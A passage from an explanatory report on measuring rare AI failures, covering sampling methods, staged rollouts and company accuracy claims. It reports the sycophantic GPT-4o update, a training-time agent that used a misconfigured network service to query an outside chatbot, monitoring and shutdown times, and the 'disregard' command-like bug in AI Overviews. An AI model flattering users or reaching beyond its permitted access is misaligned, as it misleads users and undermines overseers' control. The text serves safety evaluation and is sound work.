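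With 500 to 1,000 responses per request, the method produced estimates that generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary responses, a 10- to 20-fold reduction. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts, using 20 leading questions for each, and helped most where these failures were rarest.

But 10,000 ordinary responses are too few to confirm a rate much below 1 in 10,000, and the comparison left out requests that never failed in those 10,000. Even for a request that failed ten times, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. The method also produced some far lower estimates, including 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, but no direct test has checked a figure that low.

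### When the altered model fails in other ways

Importance sampling gives the right estimate on average as long as the altered model can produce every failure that the original can. However, the estimate from any one test can be badly wrong. For example, if the original model has two kinds of dangerous answer and the alteration makes only one of them more common, a test could miss the other kind and underestimate the failure rate.

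| Dangerous answer | Original model | Altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.0001 |
| B | 9 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 90 |

The true rate is 10 in 100,000. In 1,000 responses from the altered model, A appears about 100 times, and there is a 99.9% chance that B doesn't appear. The tester will then estimate about 1 in 100,000, ten times too low. About once in 1,000 tests, B will appear and push the estimate to about 9%, 900 times too high. The average over many tests is correct, but a developer usually runs only one.

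The developer would see no sign of a problem in the usual result, because the altered model failed 100 times and all the weights were equal. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) stresses that evenly spread weights among the failures a tester has seen don't show that the altered model covers the ones the tester hasn't seen.

Long responses make the problem worse, because the weight of a response is the product of the ratios for each word or part of a word. If the original model is only 1.2 times as likely as the altered one to choose each word of a 50-word response, its weight is about 9,100.

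Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, used the method of Angell and colleagues to estimate how often a small model writes toxic stories. The average estimate was 3% off for the level of toxicity they had set the method up to find. When they reused the same responses with a looser definition that included milder stories, the estimate was 58% too low, because the altered model had written too few of the milder ones.

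Liu and colleagues also tested the method on three categories of harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, and the average estimates were off by 31% to 129%. These results aren't strong evidence against the original claims, because Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival method and used only five runs per category. But they do suggest that the saving varies a lot between requests.

### Newer ways to find rare responses

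Yang and colleagues train a new version of the model to fail, a method they call iterative unalignment. The training rewards the model for moving towards the failure and penalises it for drifting too far from the original. The strength of the penalty adjusts automatically as the weights become more or less even. A developer can start without any examples of the failure, which is useful when nobody has seen one.

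The researchers tested it on events as rare as 1 in a billion, far rarer than any Angell and colleagues could check. This was possible because they chose very simple events, such as whether a particular word appears in the next 50 words or word parts. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so they could add up the chosen word's probabilities without waiting for it to appear.

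On GPT-2 Small, an old and small model, 128 responses after training were enough to bring 95% of estimates within a factor of about 15 of the true probability for events between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion. For events between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included.

The gains were smaller for more complicated events. When three given words all had to appear, in any order, the largest gain was 11-fold after accounting for training, although these events were also less rare. For the most common events of this kind, training took far more computation than it saved.

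The training also requires a signal that the failure is getting closer. When the failure is a single word, the signal is that word's probability. It is much less clear what the signal would be for subtly wrong medical advice, and if it reflects only some of the ways to give such advice, the estimate will omit the others.

Liu and colleagues avoid altering the model at all. Their weighted ensemble method starts many responses, pauses at intervals, and copies the unfinished ones that seem more likely to end in a failure:

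1. Start 1,000 responses, each with a weight of 1/1,000.
2. After a few words, group the unfinished responses by similar activations. Suppose ten of them, with a total weight of 0.01, look risky.
3. Replace these ten with 500 copies, each with a weight of 0.00002, and keep fewer of the others. The total weight of each group stays the same.
4. Finish the responses, usually after several more rounds of copying. If five of the risky ones end in a failure, the estimated probability is 5 × 0.00002, or 1 in 10,000.

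Because every word comes from the original model, the same responses can be reused if the definition of failure changes. When the researchers loosened their definition of toxicity, their estimates stayed within about 14% of the reference value.

The savings were modest, though: in the most fully reported test, on a failure with a rate of about 1 in 81,000, the best version was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Grouping responses by how toxic they already were did worse than direct sampling, probably because the first few words of a toxic story are often harmless.

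The average estimate in that test was also more accurate than a typical run. The best version averaged 1.29 in 100,000 over 40 runs, close to the reference value of 1.24, but the standard deviation between runs was 2.00. A developer who ran it once could easily get an estimate several times too high or too low. The reference value itself could be off by a quarter or more, because it was based on only about 13 failures in about a million responses.

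### Searching for rare queries

The methods of Angell, Yang, Liu and their colleagues estimate how often a given query produces a failure, but they don't find queries that nobody has thought of. Two other papers from 2026 estimate how often a random query causes a failure, usually with the model's random variation switched off.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only the ability to send queries and read the responses, so outsiders can use their method on commercial products. They measured how often models wrote extremely long or repetitive responses. In one test, they looked for responses of at least 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from Claude Sonnet 4.6:

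1. They sent 1,000 random queries and kept the tenth with the longest responses, which were at least 878 tokens.
2. They made small changes to those queries until they had 1,000 that all passed 878 tokens. The longest tenth of the new responses reached 1,719.
3. They repeated this and reached 8,118 tokens.
4. In the next set, about 33.5% of responses reached 20,000 tokens.

Multiplying the shares gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This estimate took 3,700 queries. Direct sampling with the same number of queries would have found about one such response. The average estimates agreed with direct sampling in four comparisons, but these were easier cases than a one-in-a-billion failure.

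Each random query was a string of 40 tokens that a computer picked from a small language model's vocabulary. People don't write like this, and a safety filter blocked 73% of the original queries to Claude. Taking the tokens from a different small model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn that their figures don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

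The method also requires failures that come in degrees. It can work for overlong responses, because a response of 8,000 tokens is partway to one of 20,000, but it usually can't for dangerous drug doses, because getting a dose right isn't partway to getting it dangerously wrong.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate how often random text will make a given token the model's top choice for the next token. They use the same idea of multiplying shares, but search among the model's activations instead of its queries. They check the results against about 4.3 billion random inputs. Even in that many inputs, an event with a probability of 1 in a billion should occur only about four times.

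The methods compared went wrong in different directions. Those that searched for inputs that produce the event often found none for the rarest events and returned an estimate of zero. An older method based on activations tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. The new method was closer to the truth on average, but its estimates were more scattered and some were far too low. Which method looked best depended on how serious underestimates were considered relative to overestimates. A developer that fears missing a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

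| Method | Access required | Lowest rate checked against direct evidence | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed activations (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights and activations | About 1 in 10,000 | Misses failures that the alteration doesn't encourage |
| Iterative unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Model weights, with extra training | About 1 in 1 billion, for simple word events | Smaller gains on complicated events; needs a signal to train on |
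| Weighted ensembles (Liu and colleagues) | Activations | About 1 in 81,000 | Single runs vary widely |
| Black-box search (Eshra and colleagues) | Queries and responses only | Four comparisons; lowest estimate about 1 in 4,300 | Depends heavily on the artificial queries |
| Search among activations (Parulekar and Liu) | Model weights and activations | About 1 in 1 billion, for one token | Scattered estimates, some far too low |

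The two methods checked at rates of 1 in a billion were tested on very small models or very simple events. The methods tested on harmful answers have been checked only at much higher rates.

### Whether the estimates extend to billions of queries

Jones and colleagues hope to forecast failures over billions of queries, which they say would require only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, twice the longest range they tested. A developer could stay within the tested range by starting from a million queries. At 500 responses per query, this would take 500 million responses, compared with the 3 billion failure-free results that the rule of three requires to show a rate below 1 in a billion. The developer could collect even fewer responses by dropping queries that look safe early on, since only the ten queries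 most likely to produce a failure affect the fitted line.

A more basic problem is that the line can only continue a pattern already present in the sample. This is reasonable if the worst queries are more extreme versions of ones the tester has seen, which may be the case when many people try to talk a model into the same forbidden answer, but much less so when a failure has a separate cause. In the invented example, the forecast for the worst of a million queries was 1 in 110. If one query in a million matches a satirical web page and always gets a false answer, the true probability is 1, and the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly show no sign of it. At a billion queries a day, this one cause would add 1,000 false answers daily.

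Billions of varied queries probably contain many causes of rare failures. Jones and colleagues tested one narrow kind of request at a time, and they acknowledge not studying what happens when the queries change after release. Replayed traffic would provide more realistic test queries, but neither they nor Angell and colleagues used it.

Angell and colleagues did combine importance sampling with a forecast for new queries. They took their 7,725 reworded requests, estimated the elicitation probability of a random 30%, and predicted how likely the remaining 70% were to include one above a given level. If F is the share of tested queries at or below that level, then for n new queries:

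chance that at least one is above the level = 1 − F^n

If 99.9% of tested queries have a failure rate of 1% or less, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries has a higher rate is 63%. The predictions were accurate, but the test was fairly easy because the random split put rewordings of the same request in both the tested and new sets, and the new set was only a little over twice the size of the tested one. The formula also can't extrapolate beyond the sample. If no tested query exceeds a given failure rate, F (the fraction at or below that rate) is 1, and the predicted chance is zero for any number of new queries.

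All of these estimates require someone to define the failure in advance. As in an ordinary test, an AI grader's false alarms can far outnumber the real failures when the failure rate is very low. None of the methods gives an upper limit on that rate that holds for any pattern of failures, whereas a clean random sample does.

Elicitation probabilities can still reveal differences between two versions of a model that both give no harmful answers in an ordinary test, since one version's probabilities may be a hundred times as high as the other's. The riskiest test queries also show where the model is close to failing, so the developer can work on those subjects before any user sees a bad answer. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the measurements after release, when the developer can refit the line as real queries arrive and won't have to forecast as far ahead.

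## Running a staged rollout and knowing what it can detect

Replays and forecasts can't include the queries people will send only after a release. A staged rollout collects some of these queries from real users while few people have the new version. Those users also experience the new version's failures, and many of them can happen without anyone at the company finding out.

### The stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by the company's own staff, and release to outsiders. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, reports that both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, the model runs in an environment cut off from the internet. Before staff can use it outside that environment, OpenAI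 tests its behaviour, partly by replaying past coding tasks. Staff then use it for real work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code, while OpenAI monitors everything it produces. Before public release, the company runs more tests, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and reviews the alarms raised during staff use.

Some companies test with volunteers after staff and before the public, as Google did for a year with the forerunner of AI Overviews. They then release the feature to a growing share of the public. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes Uber's system. In its example, 1% of users get a new feature on the first day, then 5%, 20%, 50% and 100% on the following days. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) reports that a new feature at LinkedIn took four steps of about six days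 each on average.

A company can also run a hidden stage. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes "teeing", in which engineers copy live queries to the new version and discard its responses, so users see only the old version's. This is close to the replay method but uses current queries. Like replay, it can't show how users react to the new version's answers, because they never see them.

### Comparing the new version with the old

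During the public stages, the company runs an A/B test, randomly assigning people to the new version or the old one and comparing the two groups. Engineers often call the small group with the new version the canary.

Google warns against comparing the whole product before and after a change. With a Monday release, staff would be comparing a working day with a weekend. News coverage of an AI launch would distort the comparison further, because people's queries would change when the model did. Running two groups at the same time at least exposes both to the same news.

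Staff also need separate figures for each group. In Google's example, a faulty version that gets 5% of traffic and fails on 20% of its requests raises the error rate of the whole service by only one percentage point, which staff could easily mistake for normal variation.

For a chatbot, assigning whole users to the old or new version works better than assigning single queries, because an answer from the new version can change what the same person asks next. If the old version handles that next message, its results change too, which makes the comparison less reliable.

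An A/B test can only show differences between two versions. Google's automated service for these comparisons tests whether the new version is meaningfully worse than the old one, not whether it is healthy in absolute terms (*canary analysis*, 2018). If both versions give the same wrong dose for a medicine, the comparison won't detect the error.

Most published practice for staged rollouts comes from ordinary software, where the product's own records reveal many failures. Zhao and colleagues track measures such as app crashes and successful logins. Google recommends tracking response times and the codes a server returns to mark a request as a success or failure, and advises using no more than about a dozen measures. None of these would detect a false AI answer, because it arrives on time with a success code. Someone has to grade the response or complain about it for the failure to be detected.

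### Rules for stopping

Staff will want to check the results every day or every hour, but frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If they apply an ordinary 5% significance test ten times as the data build up, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, even when the two versions are identical.

Zhao and colleagues use a sequential test, which allows for any number of looks. It alerts the developers when this range no longer includes zero:

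difference between the groups ± √[(V × (V + τ) ÷ τ) × (−2 log α − log(V ÷ (V + τ)))]

V is the variance of the measured difference, τ is the variance of the true differences that the company considers plausible, and α is the chance of a false alarm it will accept. With an α of 5% and a τ 100 times as large as V, the range extends 3.3 standard errors each way, compared with 1.96 if the company checks the results only once. Being able to check at any time therefore means that a harmful change has to be about 1.7 times as large to trigger an alert.

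The test also assumes that observations are independent, but one person's sessions tend to resemble each other. In trials with hourly checks over a week, Zhao and colleagues found that the uncorrected test raised too many false alarms. Adjusting for repeat users brought the false alarm rate below 5%.

An alert can lead the developers to turn the feature off, or the system can do so automatically. The harder decision is what to do when the result is unclear. Xu and colleagues at LinkedIn define the risk of moving to a larger share of users like this:

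risk = size of the relative change in the metric × share of users the feature affects × share of users who would get it

LinkedIn sets a minimum value for each of the last two factors, so that a very bad effect counts even if it reaches few people. If the risk is probably below a set tolerance, LinkedIn expands the feature to the largest share of users at which the risk is still tolerable. It accepts up to a 20% chance of expanding a feature when it shouldn't, but only a 1% chance of holding one back unnecessarily, because it can identify bad experiments quickly. If the test is still undecided after seven days, LinkedIn expands the feature.

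This is a sensible default for changes in clicks. In a replay of 484 past experiments, 58% could move up from a 5% share after one day, and a full week of data would have led to the same decision every time. But a company shouldn't use it for rare failures, because a week at 1% will usually reveal nothing about them, and the rule would then allow the rollout to continue.

### Exposure and detection

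Suppose a product answers a billion queries a day, and a new version gives dangerous advice once in 10 million responses. The company sends 1% of traffic to the new version for a week:

1. The new version writes 1 billion × 0.01 × 7 = 70 million responses.
2. The expected number of failures is 70 million ÷ 10 million = 7, so the chance of at least one is 99.9%.
3. If users report one failure in 100, the expected number of reports is 0.07.
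4. The chance of any report is 1 − e^(−0.07), or about 7%.

About seven people will get dangerous advice, and there is a 93% chance that the company receives no reports of it. At full release, the company can expect 100 failures and one report a day.

The next table applies the same figures to the five-day schedule from Uber.

| Day | Share of users | Failures that day | Expected reports that day | Chance of at least one report so far |
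|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 2 | 5% | 5 | 0.05 | 6% |
| 3 | 20% | 20 | 0.2 | 23% |
| 4 | 50% | 50 | 0.5 | 53% |
| 5 | 100% | 100 | 1 | 83% |

The company has only about an even chance of receiving a report before everyone gets the new version. Staff may dismiss a single report as a fake or a misunderstanding. If they wait for ten similar reports before investigating, about 1,000 failures must occur first, which takes ten days at full release.

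Detection depends as much on the share of failures that somebody notices as on the number of queries. If users reported one failure in ten, the chance of at least one report during the week-long 1% stage would rise from 7% to 50%. If an automated monitor caught half of the failures, the chance of catching at least one would be 97%, although staff would have to find it among the false alarms. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI now monitors its most advanced models in most internal and external uses.

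Because reports are so scarce, even two can be strong evidence. At a failure rate of 1 in 10 million, two or more reports would arrive in that first week only about 0.2% of the time. A company that can't accept a higher rate should stop the rollout at the second confirmed report. This rule depends on knowing how often users report failures. If they report one in ten, two or more reports would arrive 16% of the time and would be much weaker evidence. The company can roughly estimate the reporting rate by grading a random sample for a more common failure and comparing the result with the number of complaints about it. But people may report a dangerous answer more readily than a dull one.

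### How many graded responses a comparison needs

The company can grade random samples from both groups instead of waiting for reports. Suppose the old version gives false medical advice once in 100,000 responses, and the company wants to know if the new version has doubled this rate. For rare failures, the number of responses to grade in each group is about:

n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 7.85 comes from accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm and requiring an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real (80% power). With rates of 1 and 2 in 100,000, n is about 2.4 million per group. The graders would expect to find about 24 failures from the old version and 47 from the new one.

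| Old rate, which then doubles | Graded responses per group | Time to collect them, at 1% of 1 billion queries a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 24,000 | 3 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 240,000 | 34 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.4 million | 6 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 24 million | 2.4 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 240 million | 24 days |

Grading responses usually takes longer than collecting them. A small share of a large product's traffic produces 2.4 million responses in less than a day, but a person grading one response a minute, as in the earlier example, would need about 39 years to grade both groups. An AI grader is faster, and if it wrongly flags acceptable responses equally often in both groups, those errors cancel on average. They still add noise, so the comparison needs more responses. With the grader from the earlier example, which wrongly flags one acceptable response in 1,000, each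 group would need about 200 million.

Staying at a small share for longer, as companies sometimes do when a result is unclear, can be a mistake. Xu and colleagues at LinkedIn describe a change that cuts revenue by 1%. It could run at 10% of users for two weeks without anyone detecting it, while two days at 50% would reveal it and lose less revenue. At a billion queries a day, the first plan exposes 1.4 billion queries to the new version and the second exposes 1 billion.

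### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran an A/B test on its sycophantic update to GPT-4o and still released it to everyone. The flattery was common enough that sample size was hardly a problem. In a hypothetical case where the update doubled the share of sycophantic responses from 5% to 10%, grading about 430 responses from each version would have been enough to detect the increase.

But nobody was testing specifically for sycophancy. According to OpenAI's longer account of the episode, the A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of responses, and patterns of use. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company had discussed sycophancy as a risk but hadn't told its hands-on testers to look for it, and some of them were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

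The A/B test also wasn't independent of the training. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. A model trained to please people who rate its responses will probably do well in a test that counts their ratings. A larger A/B test would have measured more precisely how much users liked the update, and so given OpenAI a stronger reason to release it.

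Time was a factor too. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A short trial would record a user's enjoyment of a flattering answer but miss any regret about acting on it a month later.

OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and watched early use and feedback over the next two days. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday it began rolling back fully to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

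OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, hallucination and personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was only a proxy measure or testers' judgement and the A/B test looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.
- It would sometimes invite volunteers to try a model and give direct feedback before launch.
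- It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

The first promise matters most, because it changes what happens when testers' unease conflicts with good numbers. The volunteers may help less unless OpenAI asks them about flattery, since people who sign up to give feedback could enjoy it as much as anyone else.

### Why early users differ from later ones

Staff know how the product works and tend to use it for their jobs. Volunteers like trying new technology, and they may be quicker than other users to notice and forgive a bad answer. A company learns little from either group about users such as a worried parent who asks about a child's fever at night.

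Releasing to a random share of users solves much of this problem, but a short trial still over-represents people who use the product often. Suppose half of all users come every day and the other half come once a week. On any one day, 87.5% of visitors are daily users. LinkedIn therefore advises its teams to spend at least a full week at the main measuring stage.

A random sample also represents only the population it was drawn from. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a feature that a company tests in a couple of cities and then releases in every city. Testing an AI product in English in the United States has the same weakness when the product launches in India.

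Existing users also change their habits. Reid said in June 2026 that people were adapting to conversational search faster than she might have guessed a few years earlier. According to PPC Land, she described longer searches in which people write "I" and explain their situation, and argued that when searching is easier, people ask questions they would once have dropped.

PPC Land also reports that AI Mode queries more than doubled every quarter in the year after its US launch. When volume doubles each quarter, every quarter brings more queries than all the earlier ones combined. After a year, a failure with a constant rate per query happens about 16 times as often each day as it did at the start.

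Publicity brings new kinds of queries as well as more queries. A trial with 1% of users attracts little attention, so it gets few queries from people trying to break the product. After the launch, one amusing failure is enough to get people looking for similar ones.

### The "disregard" bug of May 2026

The bug that made AI Overviews treat "ignore" as a command is an example. In May 2026, within days of Google's annual developer conference, people noticed that searching for "disregard" produced an AI Overview reading "Understood. Message disregarded" instead of a definition. MacRumors' *Searching for 'Disregard' Breaks Google [Updated]* reports that the overview included a large blank space that pushed the dictionary results down the page. Searches for "stop" and "remember" had a similar effect, and readers soon suggested other words to try, such as "engage."

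People first suspected the new search box that Google had just announced. A spokesperson told MacRumors that the bug was unrelated to the box and that AI Overviews was misinterpreting some "action-related queries". Reid later traced the bug to Google's expansion of definitions to more words and languages. When several changes launch together, it is hard to tell which one caused a failure. This is one reason Google's engineers recommend small releases and only one canary at a time.

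The failure affected phrases as well as single words. *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal* (Mehta, 2026) describes a search for "you mean a lot to me" that produced the reply "the feeling is mutual". Mehta tried similar phrases and got some affectionate replies and some proper explanations. He wrote on 15 June that Google had not yet fixed the problem. Reid said on a podcast published on 26 June that Google had found and fixed the bug, though she may have been referring only to searches for single words.

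Reid pointed out that little was at stake, and said that Google examines medical and financial queries more closely before a launch. This is reasonable, since a missing definition does far less harm than a wrong dose. But a similar expansion could cause a serious failure elsewhere, so each one needs its own tests and rollout. After its GPT-4o update, OpenAI similarly concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch.

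Testing an expansion can be easier than testing a whole product, because the company knows exactly what it has added. Suppose Google had added 20,000 words in each of 50 languages. A program could run all million words as queries and check that each response contained a definition. A random sample of traffic would probably miss a word that accounts for one search in 50 million, but a test of the full list would include it. The list wouldn't have included Mehta's phrases, so testers would also have to try variations on any failure they found.

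### Counting the failures before a repair

The number of failures that users receive before a repair is:

failures before repair = queries a day × failure rate × days to detect and fix

OpenAI finished restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o about four days after it finished rolling out the update. If the model wrote a billion responses a day and 1% were harmfully sycophantic (both figures are invented), users would have received 40 million such responses in that time. If the Sunday-night change to the instructions halved the rate for the last two days, the total would have been 30 million. A quick partial fix can therefore be worth making before a slower complete one.

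Deciding to turn a model off can take much longer than turning it off. 日本時事新聞 reports that during OpenAI's training in September 2026, an AI agent used a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to check it three minutes later, but it took 2.5 hours to stop the work. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These are research systems, but a product with a billion queries a day would give about 104 million responses in 2.5 hours and about 405,000 in 35 seconds.

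A staged rollout reduces the number of queries, the first factor in the formula. It also delays detection, because fewer people are using the new version and reporting its failures. The next table is for a hypothetical product with a billion queries a day, where users report one failure in 100, staff act after ten reports, and the repair takes two days.

| Failure rate | Share of traffic | Time until ten reports | Failures by then | Failures during the repair | Total |
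|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 2.4 hours | 1,000 | 20,000 | 21,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 1.4 minutes | 1,000 | 2 million | 2 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 100 days | 1,000 | 20 | 1,020 |
| 1 in 1 million | 100% | 1 day | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 1,000 days | 1,000 | 2 | 1,002 |
| 1 in 10 million | 100% | 10 days | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |

It takes about 1,000 failures to produce ten reports, however many people have the new version. Starting small only limits the number of further failures while staff work on the repair. This reduces total failures by 99% if the failure happens once in 1,000 responses. If it happens once in 10 million, starting small prevents only about a sixth of the failures, and the company would have to keep the rollout at 1% for nearly three years to get ten reports. In practice, it would expand the rollout after a week or two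 and discover the failure at full release.

For rare failures, the company gains more by improving detection than by extending the rollout. If users reported one failure in ten instead of one in 100, the company would receive ten reports after about 100 failures instead of 1,000. A prominent button for reporting bad answers could therefore prevent more harm than an extra month at the 1% stage.

### Whether users should bear the risk

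Staged release is useful because no pre-release test fully reproduces real use. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) argues that some faulty changes will inevitably get past even sophisticated tests, because the test environment differs from the live one. OpenAI's replays had the same weakness. A rollout runs in the live environment and also shows how people respond to an answer and what they ask next.

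There is some evidence that staged release prevents harm in ordinary software. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports that the navigation app Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that affect users. This is the company's own estimate, and it concerns software whose failures are easier to detect than a plausible false answer.

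The people who get the new version first bear the harm from its failures. They usually haven't agreed to take part in a test, and most won't know they are in one. A company can reply that a full release would have exposed them anyway, along with everyone else. That is a good reply if the company has already done the testing it reasonably can, but not if it skipped an easy test because it expected the rollout to find the problems.

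How much this matters depends on the harm. If an overview defines a word badly for a few thousand people, they each lose a few seconds, and the company learns something useful. If a chatbot encourages someone to stop taking a medicine they need, withdrawing the model doesn't undo the harm. In the first example, about seven people would receive dangerous advice in a week, probably without anyone reporting it. The company could instead run the new version on the same 70 million queries without showing users the responses, which would produce about as many failures to find. It would have to pay for the computing and grading, and it would still need a real rollout to see how people react, but it could fix whatever it found before then.

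## Judging the claim that the vast majority of answers are good

Once a product is public, reporters and researchers look for its failures, and companies often reply that most of its answers are good. Google has said this about AI Overviews several times. The claim may well be true, but it is vague enough to be true of a dangerous product as well as an excellent one.

### How companies have used the phrase

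In early January 2026 the Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews was giving misleading health information. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, mentions dangerous recommendations for people with cancer and liver disease. By 12 January Google had removed overviews for certain medical queries, according to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* (2026). Google told the Guardian that it doesn't comment on individual removals and focuses on broad improvements. It told The Verge that it invests in the quality of overviews, particularly on health, and that "the vast majority provide accurate information" (*Google removes some AI health summaries after investigation finds “dangerous” flaws*).

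Google used the same words in an undated reply to The Conversation, a news site where academics write, about overviews that can promote conspiratorial beliefs. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, reproduces the article. In June 2026, after a German court held Google liable for false overviews, the company said it works to ensure that "the vast majority of answers provide accurate information" (quoted in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) gives the wording as "overwhelming majority of responses" in what appears to be the same statement. OpenAI used similar wording in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), where it conceded that "in some rare cases" the model may not behave as intended when someone is suicidal.

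A product that fails on 10% of responses and one that fails on 0.00001% both get the vast majority right. At a billion responses a day, the first fails 100 million times and the second 100 times.

"Accurate" is also vague. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, told the Guardian that the overviews on liver tests didn't warn that someone with serious liver disease can get normal results. A grader who checked only the numbers would pass an overview that listed every range correctly, even though it could persuade a sick person not to see a doctor.

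### From "most answers are good" to "the product is safe"

Google's replies don't say outright that AI Overviews is safe, but a worried reader will probably take them that way. The full argument would be:

1. The vast majority of the answers that the company checked are accurate.
2. The queries it checked resemble the ones people send.
3. The remaining answers are mostly harmless mistakes.
4. Mistakes don't cluster in high-stakes topics or among vulnerable users.
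5. Therefore the product is safe.

The replies supply at most the first premise.

Google has itself objected to critics' choice of queries. In July 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, called Google's AI search features an "unacceptable risk" for children. *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe* (McNeal, 2026) quotes Google's reply that the institute had used "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries" unlike real use. That's a good objection to treating the institute's results as a failure rate. It doesn't show that the bad answers are harmless, and children may well write ambiguous queries. The same objection applies to Google's own claim about "the vast majority" of answers, which comes with no description of the queries behind it.

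Mistakes are more likely to cause harm when people believe them. Few people would follow advice to eat a rock, but a wrong range for a blood test is hard to spot. Warnings could help, and Google says overviews include guidance on when to seek expert advice. However, the Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reports that the company didn't dispute two criticisms: the disclaimers are missing when medical advice first appears, and they are below the overview in smaller, lighter type.

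An AI product can also do well on average and still have safety problems. Diaz (2026) reports in *Google’s health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* that Google's health agent beat Gemini, the company's general model, on personal health tasks in a study in Nature, but 17% of the agent's summaries had safety gaps.

The fourth premise is the hardest to check from an overall average, because high-stakes topics are a small part of traffic. In Xu and colleagues' sample of trending searches, 74 of the 7,583 overviews were about health. If all 74 had been wrong and every other overview right, accuracy would still have been 99%. Overviews also appeared on 26.6% of the health queries, about twice the share for all queries. The researchers suggest that people with less experience of searching may see more overviews, because they tend to type full questions. If so, the people least able to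 spot bad answers could be getting more of them, though the study didn't measure this.

### Two products with the same accuracy

Suppose two chatbots each answer a billion queries a day, and each is 99% accurate. Each therefore gives 10 million wrong answers a day.

| Wrong answers a day | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial, such as a wrong sports score | 9,900,000 | 8,900,000 |
| Costly, such as a wrong tax deadline | 99,990 | 1,000,000 |
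| Dangerous, such as a wrong medicine dose | 10 | 100,000 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

Product B gives 10,000 times as many dangerous answers, but both companies can truthfully say that 99% of their answers are accurate.

An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't tell the two products apart either. A random sample of 10,000 responses from each should contain about 100 wrong answers. The expected number of dangerous answers is 0.0001 for product A and 1 for product B, so even product B's sample has a 37% chance of containing none. A third product that was only 97% accurate but gave ten dangerous answers a day would look worse than product B in this test, although many people would be much safer using it.

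### What an average is good for

Companies still have good reasons to measure averages. Most people use these products for ordinary things most of the time, and the product is worth using for them because the average answer is good. A chatbot that refused every medical question would avoid giving dangerous medical answers, but it would also fail everyone who had an ordinary medical question.

An average also lets us compare AI answers with what people would otherwise have read. Suppose a million people a day ask about a medicine, and the AI answer misleads 1% of them while ordinary search results would mislead 2%. A critic who counts only the AI's failures would miss that removing the AI answer would raise the number of people misled each day from 10,000 to 20,000.

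The available comparisons are less complete. Google claimed in 2024 that its overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, but published no figure for either. Xu and colleagues scored the credibility of websites from 0 to 1, and the sites that overviews cited averaged 0.732, against 0.611 for the results on the same page. This favours Google, and it held in all 19 subject categories. But the researchers also found that the faithfulness of an overview was largely independent of the quality of its sources. They cite a randomised experiment in which overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% without making users more satisfied, whereas Google's 2024 post reported higher satisfaction.

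Averages also help put anecdotes in proportion. A hundred genuine screenshots of bad answers could come from a product that fails once in ten million responses or one that fails once in ten, and only a random sample of responses can show which.

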